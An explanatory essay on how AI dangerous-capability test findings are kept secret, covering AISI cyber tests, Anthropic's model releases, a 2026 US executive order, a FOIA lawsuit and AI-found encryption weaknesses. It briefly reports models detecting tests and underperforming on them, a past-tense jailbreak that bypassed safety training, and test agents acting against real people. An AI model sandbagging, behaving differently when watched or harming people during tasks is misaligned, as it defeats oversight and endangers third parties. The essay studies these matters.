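# Secret risk findings about AI products and democratic accountability

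## Tests for dangerous abilities in AI products and who sees the results

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single frontier model can write software, answer medical questions, translate contracts and plan laboratory experiments, while earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific survey with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, uses "frontier AI" in roughly this sense.

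Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer these models to the general public. In November 2026, Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that Google's rival app, Gemini, had a billion monthly users by August 2026.

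Some of the abilities that people pay for in AI products are also useful to criminals. A model that finds security flaws for a programmer can also find them for a thief. Developers and governments therefore run dangerous-capability tests to check whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. The tests usually cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Only some of the results are made public, and people disagree about how much secrecy a democracy can accept.

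### From a question to a score to a decision

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a test called The Last Ones to see whether a model can break into a company's computer network and take it over. The testers simulated a corporate network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. They estimate that people would need about 20 hours to do this. They let each model try and counted how many steps it completed.

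Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

Somebody still has to decide what to do about that score. For later models in the same family, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Anthropic said it chose a wider safety margin for Fable because the model's cyber abilities had grown, and it accepted that its filters would also block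 some harmless requests. If Fable refuses a user's innocent question about network security, a test result may well be the reason. The company kept the split for the next version, which it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Someone must judge what a test score means before deciding how to act on it. A risk finding is the conclusion drawn about a particular model from a dangerous-capability test or safety investigation. Anthropic concluded that its September model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon, which would be CB-2. The company said it held this judgement "with some uncertainty".

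Developers often commit in advance to take certain measures if a model reaches such a level. Bengio and colleagues call these if-then commitments. In the policies they compared in February 2026, OpenAI required safeguards at its "High" level and a halt to further development at its "Critical" level, while Meta would not release a model at its "High" level.

The findings are less certain than their labels suggest. Several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons, although the tests had not shown that they would. Tests can also miss problems. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly tell tests from real use and sometimes perform below their ability when tested, and that rewording a harmful request in the past tense has bypassed safety training. Because of this uncertainty, outsiders have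 reason to want to check the findings, and the people who hold them have reason to fear that the public will misread them.

The public mostly learns of findings from a safety report, which the developer writes and publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. The industry also calls this report a system card or model card.

### Who holds a finding, and what can stop it

The developer is usually the first to find a risk, because it runs the first tests and knows the most about the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, outsiders often don't know what data a model was trained on, what safety problems arose during development, or how the model performed in internal tests. The European Union and California now require developers to disclose some information. Companies decide whether to disclose anything the law does not require.

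*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' written safety commitments, examines one policy that leaves the developer wide discretion over what to disclose. The developer commits only to "aim to share" information with the authorities when a model poses a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety, and only if sharing would help and commercial confidentiality allows it. It does not commit to publishing its test reports.

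Trade-secret law protects commercially valuable information that a company keeps confidential. A company may publish its own findings, but publication ends the protection, and the company can sue a contractor who publishes them without permission. Developers that publish a lot still decide what to redact. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a public assessment of the dangers from the company's models, lists a change to the company's redaction policy.

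Outside testers come next, if the developer gives them access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that these testers can often only type in requests and read the answers, and cannot examine the model's inner workings. They commonly get only days for the work, and AISI and the testing group Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dangers that testers have no time to look for go unfound, so nobody can publish them.

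A contract can keep an existing finding from the public. Charnock and colleagues count non-disclosure agreements among the normal legal safeguards for a developer's secrets, and such an agreement may also cover test results, depending on its wording. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore asks for clarity on whether the developer pays the tester and whether it restricts what the tester may disclose. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether an outside tester's silence about a danger is reassuring.

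Government bodies test models themselves or receive results from developers. The state can then classify a finding under national security rules, with penalties for anyone who discloses it, or tell an agency to stop publishing. In June 2026, a US presidential order called for a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber abilities, a phrase that Senator Ted Budd quotes in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The government also reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to stop publishing, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

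AISI is at the same point in the process but has behaved quite differently. It publishes scores and has disclosed its own embarrassing incidents. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI recalled that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, and said it had paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls and then resumed most of the work.

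Legislators can demand findings and write laws about them if they know what to ask for. Budd's letter to two senior White House officials was about "reports" that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing, which give legislators little to base oversight on. A legislator who reads a classified finding also cannot repeat it to voters, so it may go no further than the legislature.

Finally, the public can learn about test results from safety reports, the press and freedom-of-information requests. A request can fail even after a lawsuit. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project two months after reaching an agreement with it.

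### Four things that can be secret

"The test is secret" can mean several things, and an argument that justifies one kind of secrecy may do nothing for another.

The existence of a test is the hardest secret for outsiders to detect. People who do not know about a test cannot ask for its result. When nothing is published, they cannot tell whether the model was found safe, found dangerous, or never tested.

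Most of the dispute is about results, which can be a score, such as three successes in ten attempts, or the finding someone drew from that score.

The method includes the test questions, the tools the model had, the number of attempts and the computing power used for each attempt. A score is hard to interpret without some of these details. AISI gave the number of steps, the human working time and the number of attempts, so readers can judge what three out of ten means. There are also good reasons to withhold some of the method. A model that has seen the questions during training will get an inflated score, and a test of whether a model can help with weapons may itself contain dangerous material.

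Finally, the rule for deciding from a test result whether to release a product can be secret. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels are a public rule, though a loosely worded one. The American government's rule is much harder to find. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus read 132 pages of official records on its testing framework and still concluded, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), that almost nobody knew what was in it. An attacker would learn very little from such a rule about how to attack. But a developer who knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it, which is one argument for secrecy.

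A government or company can publish some information about a test and keep the rest secret. If it publishes the results but not the method, people have to take the results on trust. People can debate a published rule for how much danger is acceptable, but without the results they don't know whether a product meets it.

### What secrecy may damage

Critics of secret findings have three different harms in mind, and each needs its own test.

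Public debate suffers if citizens cannot argue about a policy on its facts. For example, a company might sell a filtered model to everyone and a less restricted one to vetted customers. Citizens who know the models' test scores can argue that the vetted group is too large, or that the filters are too much of a nuisance for the danger involved. Without the scores, they can argue only about whom to trust. Few citizens will ever read a safety report, but it is enough if journalists, academics and rival companies can read one and argue about it in public.

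A regulator's decisions are legitimate if they deserve acceptance from the people who must live with them. The test is whether those people can check and contest a decision. They include the developer whose model the government holds back, the customers who wanted it, and everyone exposed to a model the government lets through, who have no application pending and usually no lawyer. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Decisions about AI should arguably rest on verifiable evidence too.

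Informed consent is voluntary agreement to a risk by someone who has been told of it and understands it. A user could in principle give it by reading about a model's dangers and deciding to use the model anyway. A non-user, meaning someone exposed to a product's risks who has not chosen to use it, has no such opportunity. For example, a criminal might use a model to help take over the network of a firm that has never bought an AI product. Bengio and colleagues note that many potential harms from AI fall on such third parties.

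Car safety shows how the tests work and where one of them needs care. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts the handling of AI models with that of cars, which American government researchers crash into walls with dummies inside, sharing the data with the public and setting national standards. Citizens can then debate the standards on the facts, manufacturers and safety campaigners can check the data and dispute regulators' conclusions, and buyers can look up a car before getting into it. Pedestrians, however, never agreed to the risk, and publishing more crash data would not change that. A failed test therefore counts as damage from secrecy only to the extent that disclosure would have fixed it.

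The same secret can also pass one test and fail another. If a judge lets a developer challenge a classified finding in a closed courtroom, the developer has been able to contest the decision, but citizens still have no facts to debate.

This secrecy is not unique to AI. States have long classified bomb designs, codes and spy satellites, and democracies have tolerated it. The question is whether secrecy about AI risk findings does more damage, on each of the three tests, than secrecy about those older technologies has done. An obvious reason to think so is that private companies have put frontier models on the phones of a billion people, whereas nobody sells warheads to the public. But anyone with an account can also probe a frontier model, and many developers publish safety reports, so less may be hidden. A nuclear secret can also concern a danger to everyone alive, none of whom agreed to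 it. A fair comparison would match secret test results for AI with secret test results for the older technologies, not with bomb designs.

There are three main positions on what to do with risk findings. The first is that governments and developers should keep them secret, because publication would help attackers more than citizens. The second is that they should publish the findings, because people cannot govern or consent to dangers they do not know about. The third is that the findings may stay secret as long as the rules of secrecy are public and open to debate, and independent overseers can see the findings.

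## How US government findings about public AI models became secret in 2026

Until June 2026 the US government published at least some of its risk findings. By November its testing centre had stopped publishing them, the president had ordered a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and four government offices were withholding a seven-page set of rules from a nonprofit that had sued for it. The thin official record of these events consists mainly of an executive order, a senator's letter, some court filings and a list of withheld records. Journalists supplied much of the rest, often from unnamed sources.

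### The evaluations CAISI used to publish

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began working with OpenAI and Anthropic under President Biden, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. It tested frontier models before release and gave the public some information about the models' abilities.

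In his letter to the White House, Senator Budd (2026) cites two of these evaluations. CAISI published one in September 2025, on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the other on May 1, 2026, on the later DeepSeek V4 Pro. Budd credits CAISI with finding significant security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which businesses could then avoid.

Publishing a dangerous ability in an American product is more awkward for the US government than publishing the flaws of a rival country's products. Mythos, the Anthropic model that did so well in AISI's simulated break-in, had such an ability. Anthropic held the model back at first, according to Gizmodo, and let a limited group of companies and organisations use it to look for security flaws. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and his administration had since resisted most proposals for new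 rules. Mondaq, a site that carries legal analysis, names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the models that changed the administration's mind about oversight.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. Section 3 deals with frontier models.

Section 3(a) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for comparing AI models' cyber abilities on the same set of tests. These agencies must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence, consults other officials and then decides whether a model has crossed it. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and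 researchers "as appropriate", but the section makes no provision for telling the public.

Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a developer cannot opt out of this assessment and may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the label "isn't voluntary at all".

Section 3(b) sets up a voluntary framework through which developers can cooperate with the government before release. A developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

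The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though journalists usually describe them as a period before release, as in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The government therefore gets the model first, then the partners, and then the public, if at all. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. An earlier draft of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days.

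Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model. But the government kept all its powers under other laws, and it used one of them ten days later.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its work inside the government. According to Gizmodo's summary of the article, the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

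The reported pause goes further than the order. Section 3 covers only cyber abilities, and it does not require CAISI to stop publishing. A CAISI report on whether a model helps with biological weapons would fall outside the classified process but still be subject to the pause.

A pause also requires less justification than classification. To classify information, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, under a rule quoted by the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025). Officials don't have to meet that requirement to tell an agency to stop publishing.

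The motive for the pause is unclear. The *Journal*'s sources described a dispute over who should review models, and some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. The newspaper called the order a win for Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Fear of helping attackers may have been the main reason, but the pause would also have suited officials who wanted CAISI to matter less.

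Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on June 26, and his office released the letter four days later. The letter is weak evidence that the instruction existed, because it relies on the same *Journal* article. Stronger evidence that the centre had stopped publishing its research came in November, when an Associated Press report carried by ABC News stated that it had. The claim that CAISI stopped is therefore well supported, but the account of who told it to stop, and why, still rests on the *Journal*'s unnamed sources.

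Budd argued that open findings help American researchers and companies, and that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. He did not argue that citizens have a right to know. He welcomed the NSA's involvement and asked only that the White House let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which a government could do while still classifying its most sensitive results.

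### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In the same week as the *Journal*'s report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the more restricted form of Mythos 5, to the public. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, citing national security. Anthropic responded that it would disable them for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

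Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit against the government described below, alleges that the department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply and relied on a power that nobody had used on an AI model before. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. If so, Anthropic cut off its American customers as well, perhaps because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign.

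Two days later a senior administration official, whom the report does not name, blamed the company. The official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. This is a complaint about how a company behaved. Customers who had lost a product could not use it to judge how dangerous the product was. (Whether the law allows a restriction to rest on evidence that the affected people cannot see is a separate question.)

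The government relaxed the controls in stages. On June 26 it cleared Mythos for some American companies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Protect Democracy says the government has not published the names of those companies or the criteria for choosing them. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic said it would start restoring access on July 1, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The public had been without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

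OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, also had a limited release on June 26. Accounts differ on how hard the government pushed for the limits:

- PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the administration "pressured" OpenAI to restrict the model to a small group of partners that the administration had approved.
- The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary published that day, more cautiously described what appeared to be a restriction at the government's request.
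- Protect Democracy alleges a private agreement between OpenAI and the government, but only "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something a plaintiff believes without having direct knowledge of it.

Although a company can turn down a request, OpenAI had good reason to treat even a polite one as an order, because the government had just taken a competitor's best products off the market.

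The Foundation for American Innovation commentary argued that the order had created a licensing system in practice, despite the assurance in section 3(c). The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, as did Conner (2026) in October in *The Many Open Questions*. The case for this view is that in June two developers could not freely sell a finished product until officials were satisfied. The main point against it is that the controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days and developers could still, at least on paper, ignore the framework.

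"Licensing" may be too generous a term for the arrangement, because an applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work and now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

### A framework that was unclassified and unpublished

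The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time but declined to describe the contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds were classified and the framework was not, but that the White House was withholding all of them from the public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. An unnamed White House official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

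The next day officials briefed a group of invited companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), also citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that officials had told the companies this at the meeting. Those officials also reportedly planned a public event to promote the framework. The White House gave neither outlet a reason for the secrecy. Its own order does not require publication.

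One detail of the framework did become public. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models, which anyone can download and run, after their developers release them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

The secrecy may also have worked against the framework's purpose. Semafor reported that some in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Allied governments did not know whether they could count as trusted partners. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in early September to publish the document.

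### The lawsuit and the 30 withheld records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had already filed requests on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask federal agencies for their records. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked the agencies to list every record they withheld and the grounds for withholding it. Lawyers call such a list a Vaughn index, after the court case that established it.

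On September 1 the group sued the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It wanted the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part and the legal authority for the arrangement (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It expressly did not ask for the classified tests and thresholds. The suit is therefore about the rules of the review, and the group could win without the public learning any test results.

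The complaint gives an example of how secrecy can hamper a legislature. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had called for, but did not name the participating companies or disclose their terms. The programme appears to depend on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on September 30, and a senior official had said that without it the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress had to decide whether to renew the protection, and Protect Democracy says lawmakers had not seen the programme's terms.

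The group also argued that the information would become outdated. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release may bring another secret decision about who gets access. In a proposed order filed with the suit, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to require the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and hand over the records by September 30.

The two sides instead reached the September agreement that The Information reported. In a joint filing on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The cyber director's office replied for all four defendants on October 30, saying it had found 30 records and withheld all 60 pages.

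The most detailed account of the reply is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but it worked from the government's letter and index, which Protect Democracy had posted online, and The Information separately confirmed the refusal. The index describes these records:

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
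|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have a model before release | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The numbers refer to exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 1 protects national security information. Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret, and the government cited the same 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and the government said it had derived the names of the trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice.

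The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with what the White House said in August. The D.C. Circuit has explained that the exemption applies to properly classified information, yet the official who spoke to Axios had treated the framework as unclassified. Either that official was wrong, or someone classified all or part of the document afterwards. In the October letter, the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", though officials had already shown the document to a group of companies. Publishing it could still do harm, since those companies received it under confidentiality rules, but the government now has to explain what an adversary would learn from it.

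The first message about trusted partners is from June 25, the day before the limited releases of Mythos and GPT-5.6 and more than a month before the date on the framework. The government was apparently approving particular customers before it had finished writing the rules for approving them. The messages also provide official support for Protect Democracy's earlier allegation that the government was telling developers which customers could have a model early. Bot Mutiny's account does not identify the developers.

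The only record the government pointed to on legal authority was the May draft of an executive order, which it said included a discussion of authorities with Justice Department lawyers. The index lists nothing described as the terms of GOLD EAGLE. Other official records about the framework have become public, but those Gary Marcus read did not show what it required. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

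### The testing centre in the autumn

In August, according to the Associated Press report, Congress started asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing. The centre was poorly placed to resist. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of the parent institute has also been acting director. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI.

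The report's most serious claim, which is also its least supported, comes from two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. They said that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or soften findings to please the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. While the centre published its evaluations, outside researchers could have compared its conclusions with their own tests and noticed if they were suspiciously mild. They can't do that now that publication has ended, so it matters more whom the centre reports to.

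The White House responded to the Associated Press with a statement about other work on AI risk, including Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force and said in early October that it would assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The assessment is therefore due around the end of January 2027. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents.

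## The case for keeping risk findings secret

Few people who favour secrecy deny that citizens have an interest in risk findings, but they think publishing the findings would hurt citizens more than withholding them. The case rests on six arguments, and the US government has made only parts of it in public. Some of its reasons appear in the June executive order and in the October letter refusing Protect Democracy's request, and unnamed officials have given reporters others. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo also told agencies to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries, so theft is presumably one of the official worries. Outsiders have to reconstruct the rest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased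 models, and that it is "not entirely clear why" it keeps this quiet.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

The best example for defenders of secrecy comes from cryptography, the mathematics that hides information from anyone without the right key. Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography protects bank logins, private chats and Wi-Fi networks.

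From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. This stayed secret for months. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, and neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026),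 added that Google had also paused and that Anthropic's pause began in October. According to The Information, as quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), OpenAI's research chief warned staff that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

On December 2, the NSA publicly warned the owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to withstand attacks by a future quantum computer. In a statement with two other government offices, it said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

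Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly reported them, and consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". The companies said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Users of encryption learned that some of it was weaker than experts had believed, that the new post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses, and that users were in no immediate danger. Nobody told them which algorithms were weak, how much an attack would cost, or whether their own bank or messaging service was affected. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the standards agency NIST issued a single statement, which named no algorithms, and the experts who knew more were apparently sworn to secrecy. Some companies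 knew more than their customers. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been "briefed on something" but could not give all the details (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

### Time to repair a weakness

Defenders need to know about a weakness to repair it, and attackers can exploit it until it is repaired. Security researchers therefore usually tell a product's maker privately, wait for a fix and then publish. Anthropic and OpenAI use the same reasoning when they write that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act".

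Replacing encryption takes much longer than patching an ordinary program. The two companies hope to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, after speeding up a plan that would have taken several years. The federal government's deadline is 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). If the labs had published a working attack in the summer, they would have exposed almost everyone at once, including people who have never used an AI product.

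Most risk findings are less dangerous to publish than this one, which showed that the model can discover weaknesses in encryption and came with the weaknesses themselves. Nobody can learn how to break into a network from a score such as AISI's three successes in ten attempts. A criminal can learn from it which model is worth stealing or tricking, which is the better argument for hiding scores. But once a model is on public sale, a criminal can learn much of that by trying it.

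The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts the need for careful disclosure, particularly while experts assess a discovery and prepare defences. But Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and a pause would stop only the friendly attempts. By her reasoning, the labs were right to withhold their methods, and the NSA was wrong if it asked them to stop looking. Defenders of a pause would reply that a lab cannot leak or lose an attack it has never found. VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

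Secrecy gains time only until somebody else finds the same thing. Goldwasser doubts that a few labs or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. The independent security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A source in the same Geo News story noted estimates that China's AI models were only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, a rival could catch up well before even the quickest companies have replaced their encryption.

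The government also could not warn anyone without giving something away. The NSA's technical guidance listed the algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. On the day it appeared, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the list's contents and omissions that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common form of encryption, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Within days the rumours had become even more specific, according to Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*. Attackers who know where to look are still a long way from having an attack, and how much such hints help them is a separate question.

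Staying silent about a weakness also creates a security risk. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they are able to. The longer people keep using weak encryption, the more of these messages adversaries can collect, and later fixes can't protect those already collected. This may not matter much to most people. Security researcher Steven Bellovin, writing in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), points out that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while few people will care if someone reads their shopping history in 75 years. Exposure might matter much sooner to a dissident or a doctor.

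This argument justifies hiding the method of an attack, and any result detailed enough to reveal it, until defenders have had reasonable time to make repairs. It can also justify hiding the existence of a finding for a short period, because people search harder once they know there is something to find. That period has to end when the repairs depend on millions of people, because they must first know there is a problem. The argument does not justify hiding the rule officials use to decide whether to release a model.

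### Test questions that leak into training

Much of the text that developers train models on comes from the internet, so a model's training data may include the questions of a published test. A model that has memorised the answers to a biology test will look more dangerous than it is, and its developer may hold it back unnecessarily. A developer could also train a model to refuse or fail the test's questions, which would make it look safe while it could still help with similar tasks. Either result would mislead regulators, who would then have to write a new test. For tests on weapons, good new questions are expensive because few people have the expertise to write them.

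The cryptography findings raise a similar problem. The labs test models on cryptography before release to learn what the models can do. Once an attack is published, a later model that produces it may only be repeating its training data, so the labs lose one way to measure whether the model could have found the attack unaided. Every later model might also be able to reproduce the attack.

The US government has not offered this as a reason for its secrecy, although it fits the decision to classify the benchmarks. It is a good reason to hide the test's questions, answers and worked solutions, but not its results, its existence or the decision rule. AISI published how many steps of its simulated break-in each model completed, and those numbers contain nothing that would teach a model how to complete the steps. The secrecy also need not be permanent, because testers can publish old questions after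 replacing them, as examination boards do.

### Thresholds that developers could game

Suppose the government announces that it will review any model that scores 60 or more on a hacking test. A developer whose model scores 63 could train it to do slightly worse on the tested tasks, release it with a score of 59 and avoid the review. The model would be nearly as useful to a criminal as before. A hidden threshold makes this harder, because the developer doesn't know how far to lower the score and each point it gives up makes the product worse. Tax authorities use similar reasoning. The IRS, for example, publishes tax rates but not the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit.

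The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold for a covered frontier model, because the threshold is classified. It also warned that the public will not be able to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Officials have not said whether they are worried about gaming, so this reason for secrecy is also an inference.

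Keeping the threshold secret prevents gaming only if developers don't know it. Citizens don't train frontier models, so they can't game it. If the government told companies the threshold and withheld it from everyone else, it would have the drawbacks of secrecy without the benefit. Hiding the threshold from developers also hurts the honest ones, who can't build safeguards to meet a standard they haven't seen.

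The argument therefore covers the exact cut-off and any details of the method that would let a developer work it out. Some results may also have to stay secret, because anyone who knew the scores of all the models that had passed and failed could estimate the cut-off. Officials could still publish who decides, which dangers they consider, what follows from a decision and how a developer can appeal, since none of this would help a developer lower a score by a few points to get under the cut-off.

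### Confidentiality in exchange for information

If no law requires a developer to report a danger it has found in its model, the developer will weigh the benefits of reporting against the risks, which include lawsuits, a falling share price and rivals learning how the model works. A promise of confidentiality reduces those risks, so the government learns of more dangers, and sooner, than it would if it published everything.

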